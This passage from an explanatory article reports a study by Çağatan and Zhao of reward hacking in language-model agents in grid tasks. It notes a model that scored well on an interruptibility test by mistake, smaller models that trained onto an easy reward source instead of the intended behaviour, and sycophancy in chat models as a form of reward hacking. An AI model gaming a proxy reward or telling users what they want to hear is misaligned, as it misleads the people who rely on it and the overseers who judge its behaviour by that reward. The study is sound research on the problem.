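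A high score didn't always mean that a model had interpreted the task correctly. Another grid tests whether an agent will let someone interrupt it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score there because it misidentified the interruption tile as an item to collect and went straight to it.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Training raised that reward but didn't improve the hidden one, and sometimes lowered it. The models could already find an easy source of reward, and they settled on it before discovering the intended behavior. Using larger models, prompting them to explore and giving more precise credit to individual actions didn't solve the problem. Results like these would complicate inverse reward design, because the behavior a proxy produced depended on which strategy the model found first.

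The four models in the first set of tests date from 2025 and are well behind the best current ones, so their scores are a poor guide to how well today's models can infer a goal. The models also had no written reward to interpret. Çağatan and Zhao cite sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in OpenAI's chat models as evidence that reward hacking persists outside small grids. They note that researchers have found most recent cases in frontier models only after training, and that these models are usually too large, costly or closed to retrain in a controlled experiment.
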